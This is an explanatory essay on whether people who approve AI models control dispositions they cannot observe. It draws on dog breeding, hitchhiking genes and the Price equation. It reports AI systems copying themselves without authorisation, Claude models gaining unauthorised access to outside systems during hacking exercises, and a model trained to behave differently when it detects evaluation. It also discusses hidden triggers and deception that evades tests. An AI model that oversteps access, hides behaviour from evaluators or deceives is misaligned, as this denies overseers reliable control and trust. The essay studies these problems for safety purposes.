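# Whether gatekeepers can control AI dispositions they cannot observe

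## The argument that approving AI models is not the same as choosing their traits

Companies choose which AI models to train and release, governments can block a release, and users adopt some models and abandon others. These decisions determine which models exist and spread, much as breeders have long decided which dogs and wheat plants reproduce. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have debated whether this similarity is reassuring. Some argue that people who control the reproduction of AI models thereby control what the models become. Others argue that these people approve whole models based on the few properties they managed to check, and accept every other property without examining it.

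### How AI models reproduce

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training automatically adjusts those numbers until the model does well on examples or tasks that its developer has supplied. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and developers can make a new model out of an old one in several ways.

| How the new model arises | What it takes from the old one | Whose approval it needs |
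|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | Everything | The developer, who decides on release and withdrawal; customers, whose demand decides how many copies run; anyone at all, once the developer has published the weights |
| Someone fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on narrower material | Most of its abilities and habits | The developer or customer who orders the new version |
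| Someone trains a new model on the old one's outputs | Whatever behaviour the new model learns to imitate | The new model's developer |
| The developer trains a successor from fresh weights | Design, training data, training environments | The developer's management, and regulators where the law gives them a say |

Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even a successor trained from scratch resembles its predecessors, because developers reuse the designs, datasets and training environments that worked before. A lineage, in this broad sense, is a model plus all later models that people build from its weights, outputs, training data or design. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models the further possibility that AIs design their own descendants.

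A gatekeeper, or selector, is anyone whose approval decides whether a training run goes ahead or whether a model is released, kept in service or copied. The right-hand column of the table lists these gatekeepers. A gate is the point at which a gatekeeper makes one of these decisions.

A trait is any lasting property in which models can differ, such as speed or politeness. A disposition is a trait that consists in what a model would do in certain circumstances. Just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, a model may be disposed to help with a fraud, given the right request, before anyone makes that request. A disposition is hidden if it makes no difference to anything gatekeepers record before they decide whether to approve the model.

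Gatekeepers control a trait if it would have spread differently had they wanted something else. Suppose a firm has two candidate models with identical test results, and one of them would leave bad news out of its reports to the board. The firm releases that one because it is cheaper to run. It chose freely and could have refused both models. But even if the board had prized candour, the firm would have picked the same model from the same results, so it had no control over that trait despite controlling the release.

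### Natural selection and domestication

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, bases his argument on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour; the variants survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. Natural selection takes place wherever all three conditions hold, and none of them refers to genes or living things.

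AI development meets the conditions, Hendrycks argues. Companies and armed forces will want agents suited to their own purposes, which gives variety; new agents resemble old ones; and the more accurate, cheaper or more adaptable agents will spread faster. In an appendix he also gives a stricter version, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a trait has to be part of the cause of its bearers' success. (A trait can also spread without causing any success, by hitchhiking on another trait that does.)

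He reasons from these conditions that competition will favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest. An agent that will never break the law has fewer options than one that merely avoids getting caught, so it will sometimes lose. An agent also lasts longer if its owner finds it awkward to switch off. Firms that refuse such agents fall behind competitors that accept them.

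Hendrycks takes little comfort in humans doing the choosing, because he thinks they choose under pressure and mostly pick whatever keeps them competitive. He also argues that people will judge AIs by their results without knowing how the AIs achieved them, so harmful methods will spread along with the successful agents as long as nobody detects the methods.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet them too, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by seldom letting aggressive dogs breed. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent does the choosing. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of starting from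 the broad meaning of "natural selection" and drawing conclusions that hold only for the blind kind.

They propose domestication as the better comparison and adopt the most common criterion in biology, which counts a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats meet it only partly, since most choose their own mates. AI models so far meet it fully, because humans decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the paper, Boudry (2025) says that the selection pressure comes from designers, programmers, consumers and regulators, and that by and large they want friendly, cooperative products.

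Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not undermine this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. They concede that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could select AIs for lethality and keep full control of their reproduction. The two philosophers would also share much of Hendrycks's alarm if AIs went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

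They introduce the idea of domestication with a passage from *On the Origin of Species* in which Darwin turns from the breeder's work to nature's, and Boudry quotes it again in the popular version. They conclude from it that selection is the same process whether or not anyone intends the outcome. But Darwin also limits the breeder's power in that passage, writing that man "can act only on external and visible characters", while nature can act on every internal organ. A pigeon fancier who likes a fan-shaped tail can select for it, but he cannot select for or against a weak heart that affects neither the tail nor anything else he looks at.

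Boudry and Friederich come close to the same point when they discuss how little engineers understand about how neural networks work. Breeders before modern genetics were "fumbling in the dark", they write, and a crop could turn poisonous when a dormant gene became active again, as happened with potatoes. AI development may be returning to that condition. They conclude that ignorance of the mechanism does not make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness, and they may well be right. But the potatoes raise a different worry, because breeders controlled what was planted and still got poison they had not selected for.

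### The exchange in PNAS

The dispute reached *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, on 20 April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, an article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple digital replicators.

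*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's long essay on the article, equates the breeder scenario with domestication. But Müller and colleagues doubt that breeders of AI will stay in charge. Farmers chose animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can control the animal. Developers choose models for cognitive ability, and humans gained control over animals by having more of it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that millennia of breeding made livestock easier to control, whereas selection for intelligence will make AIs more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape control.

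Boudry responds with the example of chess programs, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. These programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. Chess is a favorable example for his argument, though, because playing it never requires a program to act on anything beyond the board.

Boudry quotes two further objections from the article, both about the gatekeepers themselves. When developers publish a model's weights, others can easily copy and modify it, and users, hobbyists and competitors all help determine which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that medieval crop varieties and dog breeds also came from thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this was still domestication. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same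 journal, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but expect regulators to struggle to govern by it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

The other objection is about what selectors can see. Müller and colleagues write that current models already show skill at deception, and that hidden triggers (cues that set off otherwise absent behaviour) persist under ordinary safety measures. Such traits make it harder for selectors to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Boudry thinks most of the apparent deception comes from training on human writing, because a model placed in a story about a rogue machine continues the story accordingly. He adds that laboratories select against such behaviour when it appears.

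The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and then tests the result. Müller and colleagues place it among the techniques that are edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that two tests designed by humans, a set of software bugs to fix and a set of coding challenges, largely decide which agents are used to produce new ones. Humans therefore control the selection in this system, but any agent that scores well on the tests can pass, along with whatever other traits it happens to have.

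Boudry condensed his case into a commentary for *PNAS*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They appeal to the precautionary principle and note that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in experiments. They also argue, more narrowly, that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because the evaluation of increasingly complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures.

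An organism's phenotype is its observable form and behaviour, as opposed to its genes. A phenotypic test of an AI model samples its behaviour, so it easily misses anything the model does rarely. If a model fails disastrously in one conversation out of a million, a test of ten thousand conversations has about a one per cent chance of catching the failure.

In his later essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that evaluation will be phenotypic, calling this "probably true, and not without risk". He denies that this is new, since breeders chose dogs by their looks and behavior for millennia without understanding the genetics, and only recent techniques such as gene editing changed that. He disputes more firmly that current AIs deceive anyone in a sense that should worry an evolutionary biologist. A moth with false eyes on its wings descends from moths that left more offspring because their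 deception worked. Boudry maintains that a language model's future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives once it is in use.

### The argument in five steps

Darwin's remark about visible characters, Hendrycks's point about undetected methods and the reply in *PNAS* together suggest an argument that none of them needs selfish AIs to make:

1. Gatekeepers decide on the basis of what they observe.
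2. Some consequential dispositions make no difference to what gatekeepers observe.
3. Those dispositions pass to later models together with the traits that gatekeepers choose.
4. So the spread of those dispositions does not depend on what gatekeepers want.
5. Control over a trait requires that its spread depend on what gatekeepers want.

If all five hold, gatekeepers lack control over such dispositions even when no model reproduces without their approval. Such a disposition could be a dormant fault, like the one in the potatoes, and need not involve any motive.

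Hardly anyone contests premise 1, that gatekeepers go by what they observe. Hendrycks hopes that tools for inspecting a network's internals will let people observe more than behaviour, which would add to the evidence but leave the premise intact. He is confident of premise 2, that some consequential dispositions do not show up in the evidence, and so are Müller and colleagues. Boudry accepts that judging by phenotype is risky, but he rejects their most alarming example, an AI that conceals aims of its own.

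They disagree more sharply about premise 3, which concerns inheritance. Hendrycks thinks any similarity between successive models is enough for traits to persist. A small experiment shows how one trait can affect another. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let AI agents compete in a simulated market that charged them for the length of their output but not for errors. The agents' accuracy on arithmetic fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. Anyone could have measured that loss, so the experiment is evidence about how traits are linked but leaves open whether hidden traits behave the same way.

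Boudry and Friederich think inheritance is looser in AI because developers borrow from rival lineages and replace whole designs at once, which mixes lines of descent and weakens natural selection. They add that a Darwinian account of deception requires each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without designers ever responding effectively. Premise 3 requires less, since a disposition can persist without growing stronger.

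A critic could accept the first three premises but resist premise 4, that these dispositions spread independently of what gatekeepers want, because gatekeepers do more than pick among finished models. Boudry and Friederich stress that engineers also direct how models vary, and the board that prized candour might have trained for it or ordered a different test. Hendrycks is less hopeful about training and testing. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations, sometimes severely, yet aggressive people who restrained themselves while others were watching still passed on the inclination.

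Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control over reproduction. By that standard, gatekeepers are in control even if the models have dispositions they cannot observe, so to that extent the dispute over premise 5 is about a definition. But Boudry and Friederich also use domestication to predict what AIs will be like, and that prediction rests on their claim that under domestication "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". If premise 4 is true, hidden dispositions do not depend on the gatekeepers' desires.

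## How a trait nobody chose can spread

If a hidden disposition becomes common for reasons other than gatekeepers' wishes, something else must be spreading it. Biologists know several ways a trait can spread through a population without benefiting its bearers, and breeders have encountered all of them. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober drew the most useful distinction for telling them apart.

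### Selection of and selection for

Sober explained it with his young son's toy, in a passage that the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reproduces. A closed cylinder holds balls of different sizes and a stack of plastic discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. When somebody shakes the cylinder, each ball falls until it reaches a disc it can't get through, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom. Balls of the same size also happen to have the same colour, and the smallest are black, so enough shaking sends all the black balls to the bottom.

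"The small ones" and "the black ones" both correctly describe the balls the toy selected, since they are the same balls. But they got through because they were small. In Sober's terms, there was selection of black balls but no selection for blackness. A large black ball would have got stuck higher up, and a small pink one would have reached the bottom.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* a trait in living things. There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average (better at surviving and reproducing) than those that lack it, whether or not the trait causes the difference. There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

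Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, imagines a population in which only some animals have hearts at first, but all of them do a few generations later. Pumping and thumping have spread equally. To find out which helped, a biologist could muffle the sound without affecting the pumping, then stop the pumping while keeping the sound, and see which animals did worse. Geneticists do something similar when two genes always occur together, disabling one, then the other, then both.

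Release decisions fit the same pattern. The firm that picked the cheaper of two models with identical test results also got a model that leaves bad news out of its reports. Selection for low cost led to selection of the bad habit. Since gatekeepers see no trace of a hidden disposition, it cannot be their reason for approving a model. It can spread through their decisions only by luck or because the models that have it also have something gatekeepers like.

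### Hitchhiking, luck and genes with two effects

John Maynard Smith and John Haigh introduced the term "hitchhiking" in a 1974 paper on how a favourable gene affects neighbouring genes. A chromosome is a long string of genes. A useful mutation first appears on one chromosome, next to certain versions of other genes, and animals that inherit the mutation usually inherit those versions too. As the mutation spreads, these versions spread with it, even if they are useless or slightly harmful.

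Recombination eventually separates the useful mutation from its neighbours. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes swap stretches, and the mutation can end up next to different genes. This soon separates genes that are far apart on the chromosome, but genes close together can be inherited together for a very long time. A harmful variant near the useful mutation may therefore spread to every member of the population before a swap separates the two.

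A version of a gene can also become common by luck, which biologists call drift. Each generation's genes are a sample of the previous generation's, and in a small sample the proportions can change a lot by chance. A rise through drift in one generation does not make a rise in the next more likely. A hitchhiker that has just become more common, however, will probably become more common again, because the gene next to it is still spreading.

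Sometimes a single gene has two effects, which biologists call pleiotropy. Sober notes that selection for the useful effect then makes both common, even if the other is harmful. From outside, this looks just like hitchhiking, but recombination can't separate the effects because one gene produces both. A breeder who wants only one of them has to find a different gene that produces it.

Deafness may have spread among Dalmatians in this way, through breeding for a white coat. Variants of the MITF gene turn the coat white by keeping pigment cells out of parts of the skin, and many Dalmatians are born deaf. Geneticists widely accept that the white coat contributes to the deafness, though the evidence linking MITF to deafness is weaker. *De-novo and genome-wide meta-analyses identify a risk haplotype for congenital sensorineural deafness* includes a new analysis of data from 304 British and American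 Dalmatians. Six of the ten DNA markers most closely associated with deafness lay near MITF, but none passed the usual statistical threshold for a genome-wide search.

For AI models, "linkage" is a convenient name for anything that makes two traits tend to occur together, whether or not it resembles a chromosome. This definition leaves open what produces the linkage.

### The Dalmatian's uric acid

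Dalmatians have another inherited defect, and geneticists attribute this one to hitchhiking. Nearly all mammals convert uric acid, a waste product, into allantoin before excreting it. Humans, great apes and Dalmatians excrete uric acid itself, which makes Dalmatians prone to urinary stones. Dalmatians' livers contain a working enzyme for the conversion, but uric acid does not enter the liver cells properly, and their kidneys fail to reabsorb it from the urine.

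Bannasch, Safra and colleagues (2008, *Mutations in the SLC2A9 Gene Cause Hyperuricosuria and Hyperuricemia in the Dog*) looked for the cause in the descendants of a single Pointer that breeders had crossed with Dalmatians. These dogs differed in how much uric acid they excreted, so the team could check which stretch of DNA was inherited with the defect. They narrowed the search to a region with four genes and found a mutation in one, SLC2A9, which encodes a transport protein. All 247 Dalmatians they tested had two copies of the mutation, and none of 378 dogs from 58 other breeds had any. The team did, however, find it in two Bulldogs and two Black Russian Terriers that had formed urate stones.

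The defect is recessive, so only dogs with two copies of the mutation have it. While the mutation was rare, most carriers would have had one copy and normal urine, and breeders could not have told them from other dogs.

According to Bannasch and colleagues, the mutation "probably" reached every Dalmatian because breeders selected for more distinct spots. Earlier breeding experiments had suggested that the uric acid gene sits close to a gene that influences spot size. If so, breeders who chose dogs with large, solid spots also tended to choose the mutation, until the breed had no normal copies left. Vasiliadis, Metzger and Distl (2020), in *Demographic assessment of the Dalmatian dog*, found that all of the roughly 300 German Dalmatians they examined had two matching copies of a stretch of about 418,000 DNA letters around SLC2A9. They estimate from its length that the mutation became universal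 in the breed about 119 generations ago, or roughly 515 years. Scientific study of the defect began only in 1916, when Benedict noticed how much the uric acid metabolism of Dalmatians resembles that of humans.

Later genetic research has not made this certain. In *R-locus for roaned coat is associated with a tandem duplication*, Kawakami, Jensen and colleagues (2021) found that all 262 Dalmatians they sampled carry duplicated DNA that gives other breeds a roan coat, in which coloured and white hairs mix. They suggest that a second gene, on the same chromosome as SLC2A9, turns this mixture into clean spots. Their best marker for that gene lies 2.9 million DNA letters from the uric acid mutation. About 98% of Dalmatians had two copies of the marker, compared with 2% of roan dogs, but four mixed-breed dogs without Dalmatian-like spots also had two. The spot gene therefore remains unidentified.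 SLC2A9 itself might even affect the spots, which would make this a case of pleiotropy.

Luck is the other rival explanation. *Frequency of five disease-causing genetic mutations in a large mixed-breed dog population* lists about twenty breeds with the same mutation, most of them not closely related, so the mutation must be old. A few early Dalmatians with many descendants could have spread it through the whole breed by chance. Hitchhiking, unlike luck, explains why the breed with the unusual spots is also the one in which every ordinary pedigree dog has the defect, but a single breed is weak evidence.

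Whatever the mechanism, breeders did not have to accept the defect to get the coat. Most of the Pointer's descendants with low uric acid have spots large enough for the breed standard.

### The Price equation

Sober's toy leaves out reproduction. *From Toys to Games*, a philosophical paper that uses the toy to explain how correlated traits evolve, argues against picturing natural selection as a filter. A sieve sorts one batch of balls once, while breeders and AI developers make new candidates from the ones that passed and sort again, so small differences can build up. In the early 1970s, the geneticist George Price published an equation that tracks this process.

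Harris derives it on the way to his own model, in which humans decide which AIs receive computing power. With slightly different symbols, let z be the value of some trait in a candidate model, and let w be the candidate's fitness, here the rate at which it passes the gate and people build on it. Z and W are the averages of z and w over all candidates. Finally, z′ is the average value of the trait among the new models that come from a candidate. From one round to the next, the average value of the trait changes by

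ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E[w × (z′ − z)] / W

E is the average over all candidates. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if candidates with a high z tend to have a high w, negative if they tend to have a low w, and zero if there is no such tendency.

Selection weights each candidate by how often people build on it, so a model that people build on twice as often as the average counts double. Recalculating the average of z with these weights changes it by Cov(w, z) / W, the selection term. New models may also differ from the ones they came from, and averaging those differences with the same weights gives the rest of the equation, which Harris calls the mutation term.

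Because the selection term contains only a covariance, a trait becomes more common if models that have it pass more often, whether the trait helped them pass or merely accompanied something that did. The equation therefore measures selection of traits, but finding out which traits were selected for, meaning which ones helped models pass, takes an experiment like the one with the muffled heart.

The mutation term includes anything developers do to the models between rounds. It is negative for a disposition if they train it out of their models, and positive if their training instils it by accident. Boudry and Friederich's observation that engineers direct how models vary is a claim about this term. If the term is large enough, it can outweigh anything that happens at the gate.

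Many dispositions are a matter of yes or no. Let z be 1 for models that have the disposition (the carriers) and 0 for all others. Z is then simply p, the share of carriers. If a is the rate at which carriers pass, b the rate at which others pass, and new models always take after old ones, the equation shrinks to

Δp = p × (1 − p) × (a − b) / W

When carriers and others pass equally often, a − b is zero and the share does not move.

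### An invented example

Suppose that 10% of a large pool of candidate models carry a hidden disposition, and that the models that pass the gate serve as the basis for the next pool. If carriers and non-carriers both pass 30% of the time, carriers will still make up 10% of the next pool and every later one, so being hidden protects the disposition from removal but doesn't spread it.

Now suppose the disposition tends to occur in more capable models, so carriers pass 45% of the time. The average pass rate is 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.315, and the carriers' share after one round is 0.045 / 0.315, or about 14%. Each round multiplies the ratio of carriers to others by 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5. That ratio starts at one to nine, and after five rounds carriers make up 46% of the pool.

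Suppose next that the gatekeepers add a test that catches a fraction d of the carriers that would otherwise have passed, so the disposition is no longer completely hidden. Carriers then pass at a rate of 0.45 × (1 − d), which is below 0.30 only if d is greater than 1 − 1/1.5, or one third.

| Situation | Carriers at the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
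| No link with capability, no test | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Link, no test | 10% | 14% | 27% | 46% |
| Link, test catches a fifth of carriers | 10% | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| Link, test catches a third | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Link, test catches half | 10% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 2.6% |

The test that catches a fifth of the carriers could easily mislead its users. They would reject bad models in every round and could cite these rejections as proof that the test works, while the disposition's share of the approved models more than doubled.

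The stronger the link, the more carriers the test has to catch. If carriers passed three times as often as other models, the test would have to catch more than two thirds of them, but if they passed only a tenth more often, catching 10% would be enough. False alarms also increase the share it has to catch. If the test also rejects a tenth of the harmless models, it has to catch more than 40% of carriers in the original example, because the harmless models now pass less often too.

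The example assumes perfect inheritance and a link that never weakens, and both assumptions make the outcome worse. Recombination weakens the links between genes, and the mixing of lineages that Boudry and Friederich point to may do the same in AI. If the carriers' advantage started at 50% and halved every round, their share would reach 20% after five rounds without a test and level off at about 21%.

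### A few models, each copied millions of times

These percentages describe large pools, but gatekeepers often approve only a few models, and people then run many copies of each.

If the gatekeepers in the example approve a single model, 14% becomes the probability that this model is a carrier, rather than the share of carriers in the next round. Most likely it isn't a carrier, and the disposition vanishes. If it is, every copy has the disposition, and so does everything developers build from it.

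With no link, the actual share typically differs from the expected share p by about the square root of p × (1 − p) / n, where n is the number of models that gatekeepers approve. If p is 10%, that is about one percentage point for a thousand approved models and 17 points for three. Copies of a model don't add to n, because they all carry the disposition or all lack it.

Dog breeders call this the popular sire effect. Vasiliadis and colleagues studied Dalmatian pedigrees that include 18,061 dogs born between 1995 and 2015, and found that 22 ancestors account for half of the genetic diversity among those dogs. They used DNA to estimate the breed's effective population size at 69, which means chance affects its genes about as strongly as it would in an idealised population of 69 animals. A base model that many firms fine-tune for their own products is the AI equivalent of a popular sire.

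Luck usually eliminates a rare disposition. If gatekeepers approve one model per round and the disposition has no link to capability, it has a 90% chance of disappearing and a 10% chance of taking over. Luck and linkage equally support the premise that hidden dispositions spread independently of what gatekeepers want, since the gatekeepers' wishes play no part in either. But only a link with capability pushes in the same direction every time. Someone who discovers a bad disposition in one dominant model therefore cannot infer that the disposition and capability go together, because a single case could be due to luck.

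### Whether having a mind helps the breeder

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argue that natural selection cannot distinguish between two traits that always occur together, because it responds only to how well a trait correlates with success, and both traits correlate with it equally well. Selecting for one of them would require some sensitivity to what would happen if one trait occurred without the other. They thought that breeders can do this because breeders have minds. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, in *I review What Darwin Got Wrong and The Greatest Show on Earth* (2010), on his website Why Evolution Is True, quotes their view that "only minds are sensitive to distinctions among counterfactuals". Coyne's example is the bulldog, whose breeders selected for the squashed face and got breathing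 problems as a by-product. In replies to critics for the paperback, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini add that one can ask breeders which trait they were selecting for.

Sober answers that selection for a trait depends on what causes success, which requires no mind. The toy sorts for size without having intentions, and Fodor had conceded this in an earlier paper. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that if "selected for" just means "causes success", then being selected for cannot explain why a trait succeeded. That dispute is about natural selection, so Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's claim about breeders can be judged separately. It is true in one sense and false in another.

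If asked how they chose which dogs to breed, a Dalmatian breeder in 1800 would have mentioned spots but not uric acid. So, judging by the breeder's reasons, the breeder was selecting for spots.

It is not true of the puppies. As long as every well-spotted dog had the defect, anyone who chose dogs by their spots also chose the defect. The breeder would no doubt have accepted a well-spotted dog without the defect if there had been one, just as the toy would have let a small pink ball through. But if that dog had appeared alongside an equally handsome one with the defect, a breeder who could not tell which one had the defect would have chosen by temperament or tossed a coin, however sincerely they wanted healthy dogs.

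Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini know that intending to separate two causes isn't enough. In their replies, they mention suppressing one cause to see whether the effect persists, and taking the system apart to see how it works, which scientists can do and natural selection can't. But these are ways of getting evidence, and breeders who haven't used one of them can't separate the causes any better than a sieve can. Bannasch and colleagues needed dogs in which the traits could be inherited separately, which the cross with the Pointer provided, and a urine measurement to show which puppies had the defect.

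Coyne's bulldogs differ from the Dalmatians because anyone can hear a bulldog struggle for breath. Perhaps nobody can breed the face without the breathing problems, but breeders can refuse both, and those who cared more about breathing would choose dogs with longer muzzles. So the breathing problems are under the breeders' control, even though no breeder ever selected for them. The early Dalmatian breeders had no such control over uric acid. If they had preferred smaller spots, they might have spread the defect less, but only by accident. Even breeders who would gladly have given up the spots for a healthier dog had no reason to think they faced that choice.

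## What makes a disposition observable to testers and users

Breeders who looked at the Dalmatians' coats could not see the dogs' excess uric acid, but anyone who measured it in the urine could have found it. Whether an AI model's disposition is observable also depends partly on how people look for it, so a disposition is hidden only relative to particular people and the tests they use.

A trait is observable through a set of tests if it changes the probabilities of the results that reach decision-makers. The definition uses probabilities because models respond partly at random. If two models differ only in that one has the trait, and each possible set of results is as likely from one model as from the other, those tests cannot reveal the trait. If the probabilities differ, the trait is observable to some degree, though perhaps only slightly, as with a failure so rare that most tests miss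 it.

### Models that no test can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026) builds a theorem on this idea in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. An evaluation regime, E, is any finite procedure for interacting with a model, such as asking it a fixed set of questions or having a team try to provoke bad behaviour. The regime determines H_E, the finite set of exchanges that testers might see, out of the unlimited number the model could have.

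A hypothesis, θ, is a complete account of how a model behaves in every possible exchange. It specifies the probability

π_θ(a | h, z)

that the model gives response a when the exchange so far is h and the model also has some further information z. This could be the wording of its instructions, or any other cue that tends to differ between tests and ordinary use.

The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that gives every possible test result the same probability as the true hypothesis does. If the set contains more than one hypothesis, no one can tell from the test results which is true. A disposition is hidden from the tests when the set includes both a model that has it and an otherwise similar model that lacks it.

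According to the theorem, no test within E can distinguish two possible models that behave identically throughout H_E but differently somewhere outside it. The theorem assumes that testers see behaviour only within H_E and that the possible models include some whose behaviour depends on z.

The proof calculates the probability of a given exchange by multiplying the probabilities of each thing the testers say and each response, then averaging over the cues the model might receive during testing. The testers' probabilities are the same for both models, and so are the response probabilities, because by assumption the models respond identically in every exchange the testers could see. Every possible record is therefore equally likely to come from either model, and no rule for judging the records can do better than guessing.

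The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that such a pair exists. That assumption is reasonable for possible models, since a finite test always leaves some situations untried, but this doesn't show that developers actually produce such models. Santos-Grueiro notes that the problem disappears if something else determines how a model behaves outside the test, as it would if training could only produce models that behave consistently.

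The argument doesn't strictly depend on cues, but Santos-Grueiro includes them because they determine whether more testing helps. Testers may find a fault that appears in an untried situation by trying more situations. But if the fault appears only when a certain cue is missing, and every test contains that cue, more tests won't reveal it.

Santos-Grueiro uses a simulation to show that two programs can look equally safe in testing but behave very differently in use. Each program has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. All the test layouts have guardrails, but only half the layouts in later use do. One program always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are sparse. Over 100,000 simulated runs each, the first program failed 0.009% of the time in the test and 0.024% in use, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in the test and 48% in use. Santos-Grueiro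 also trained a small language model to follow one policy when its instructions announced an evaluation and another otherwise. He designed both demonstrations so that testing would not reveal behavior in use, so they show that this is possible, not that it is common.

### What a passed test is worth

Santos-Grueiro says his result does not make tests useless. If a model misbehaves during a test, that shows it misbehaves in at least some conditions, and if it passes, that rules out every hypothesis under which it would have failed.

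Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 90 behave well everywhere, five misbehave openly and five misbehave only outside the test. A test that catches every open offender leaves 95 models, so the share of bad ones falls from 10% to about 5%. Running the same test again would not lower that share further, so testers have to change the test to find the other five. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, likewise argues that approved outputs are not enough, and that testers should check whether a disposition stays stable when circumstances and incentives change.

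Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let I be the amount of information that everything the model sees gives it about which of the two it is in, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If tests and use are equally likely, the probability of any response can differ between them by at most

√(2 × I)

If no cues distinguish tests from ordinary use, the information I that cues give a model about which one it is in is zero, and the model behaves the same in both. If the cues let the model guess correctly 55% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance, I is about 0.005 nats and the rate of any behavior differs by at most ten percentage points between tests and ordinary use. Testers can therefore limit this difference by making tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use, even if they don't know what the model is disposed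 to do.

In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from June 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, simulate how a new model would behave once deployed. They take real conversations with a recently deployed model, remove identifying details, and use the beginnings as the starting point for the simulation. This makes tests more representative and gives models less reason to suspect that they are being tested. But people may ask a more capable model for things that don't appear in conversations with an older one.

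### Four reasons a disposition stays hidden

The simplest reason a disposition goes unobserved is that nobody tested for it. This seems to have happened at OpenAI with a model built for long tasks, which the company stopped using internally for a time after several incidents. It concluded that safeguards should check what a whole sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. OpenAI then turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and reports that improving results on those tests also led to safer behaviour in use. The disposition was not especially hard to detect, so testers could measure it once they knew what to look for.

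Sometimes testers know what to look for, but the circumstances that trigger it are too rare to come up in testing. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, they would need about three million conversations that resemble real ones.

Four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models show how rare a trigger can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, among transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about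 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a very low rate, but very few of those transcripts can have combined a supposed simulation with a live connection, so we can't tell from the total how often Claude breaks into real systems when they do. Storing a transcript also doesn't mean that anyone has observed what is in it. In the fourth incident, the evidence existed for seven months but could not affect anyone's decision during that time.

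Other dispositions matter only in situations that testers cannot safely create. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out, nobody can give an AI a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe just to see whether it takes it. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model with full control of its payments would divert money. The bank can give the model the real system and risk the money, or it can test the model on a replica, which answers the question only if the model would behave the same way with the real system. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* notes that checking this requires data from real use. For example, testers could count how often models mention a test in their reasoning, but to find out whether that count predicts behaviour, they would still have to watch the models in the real situation.

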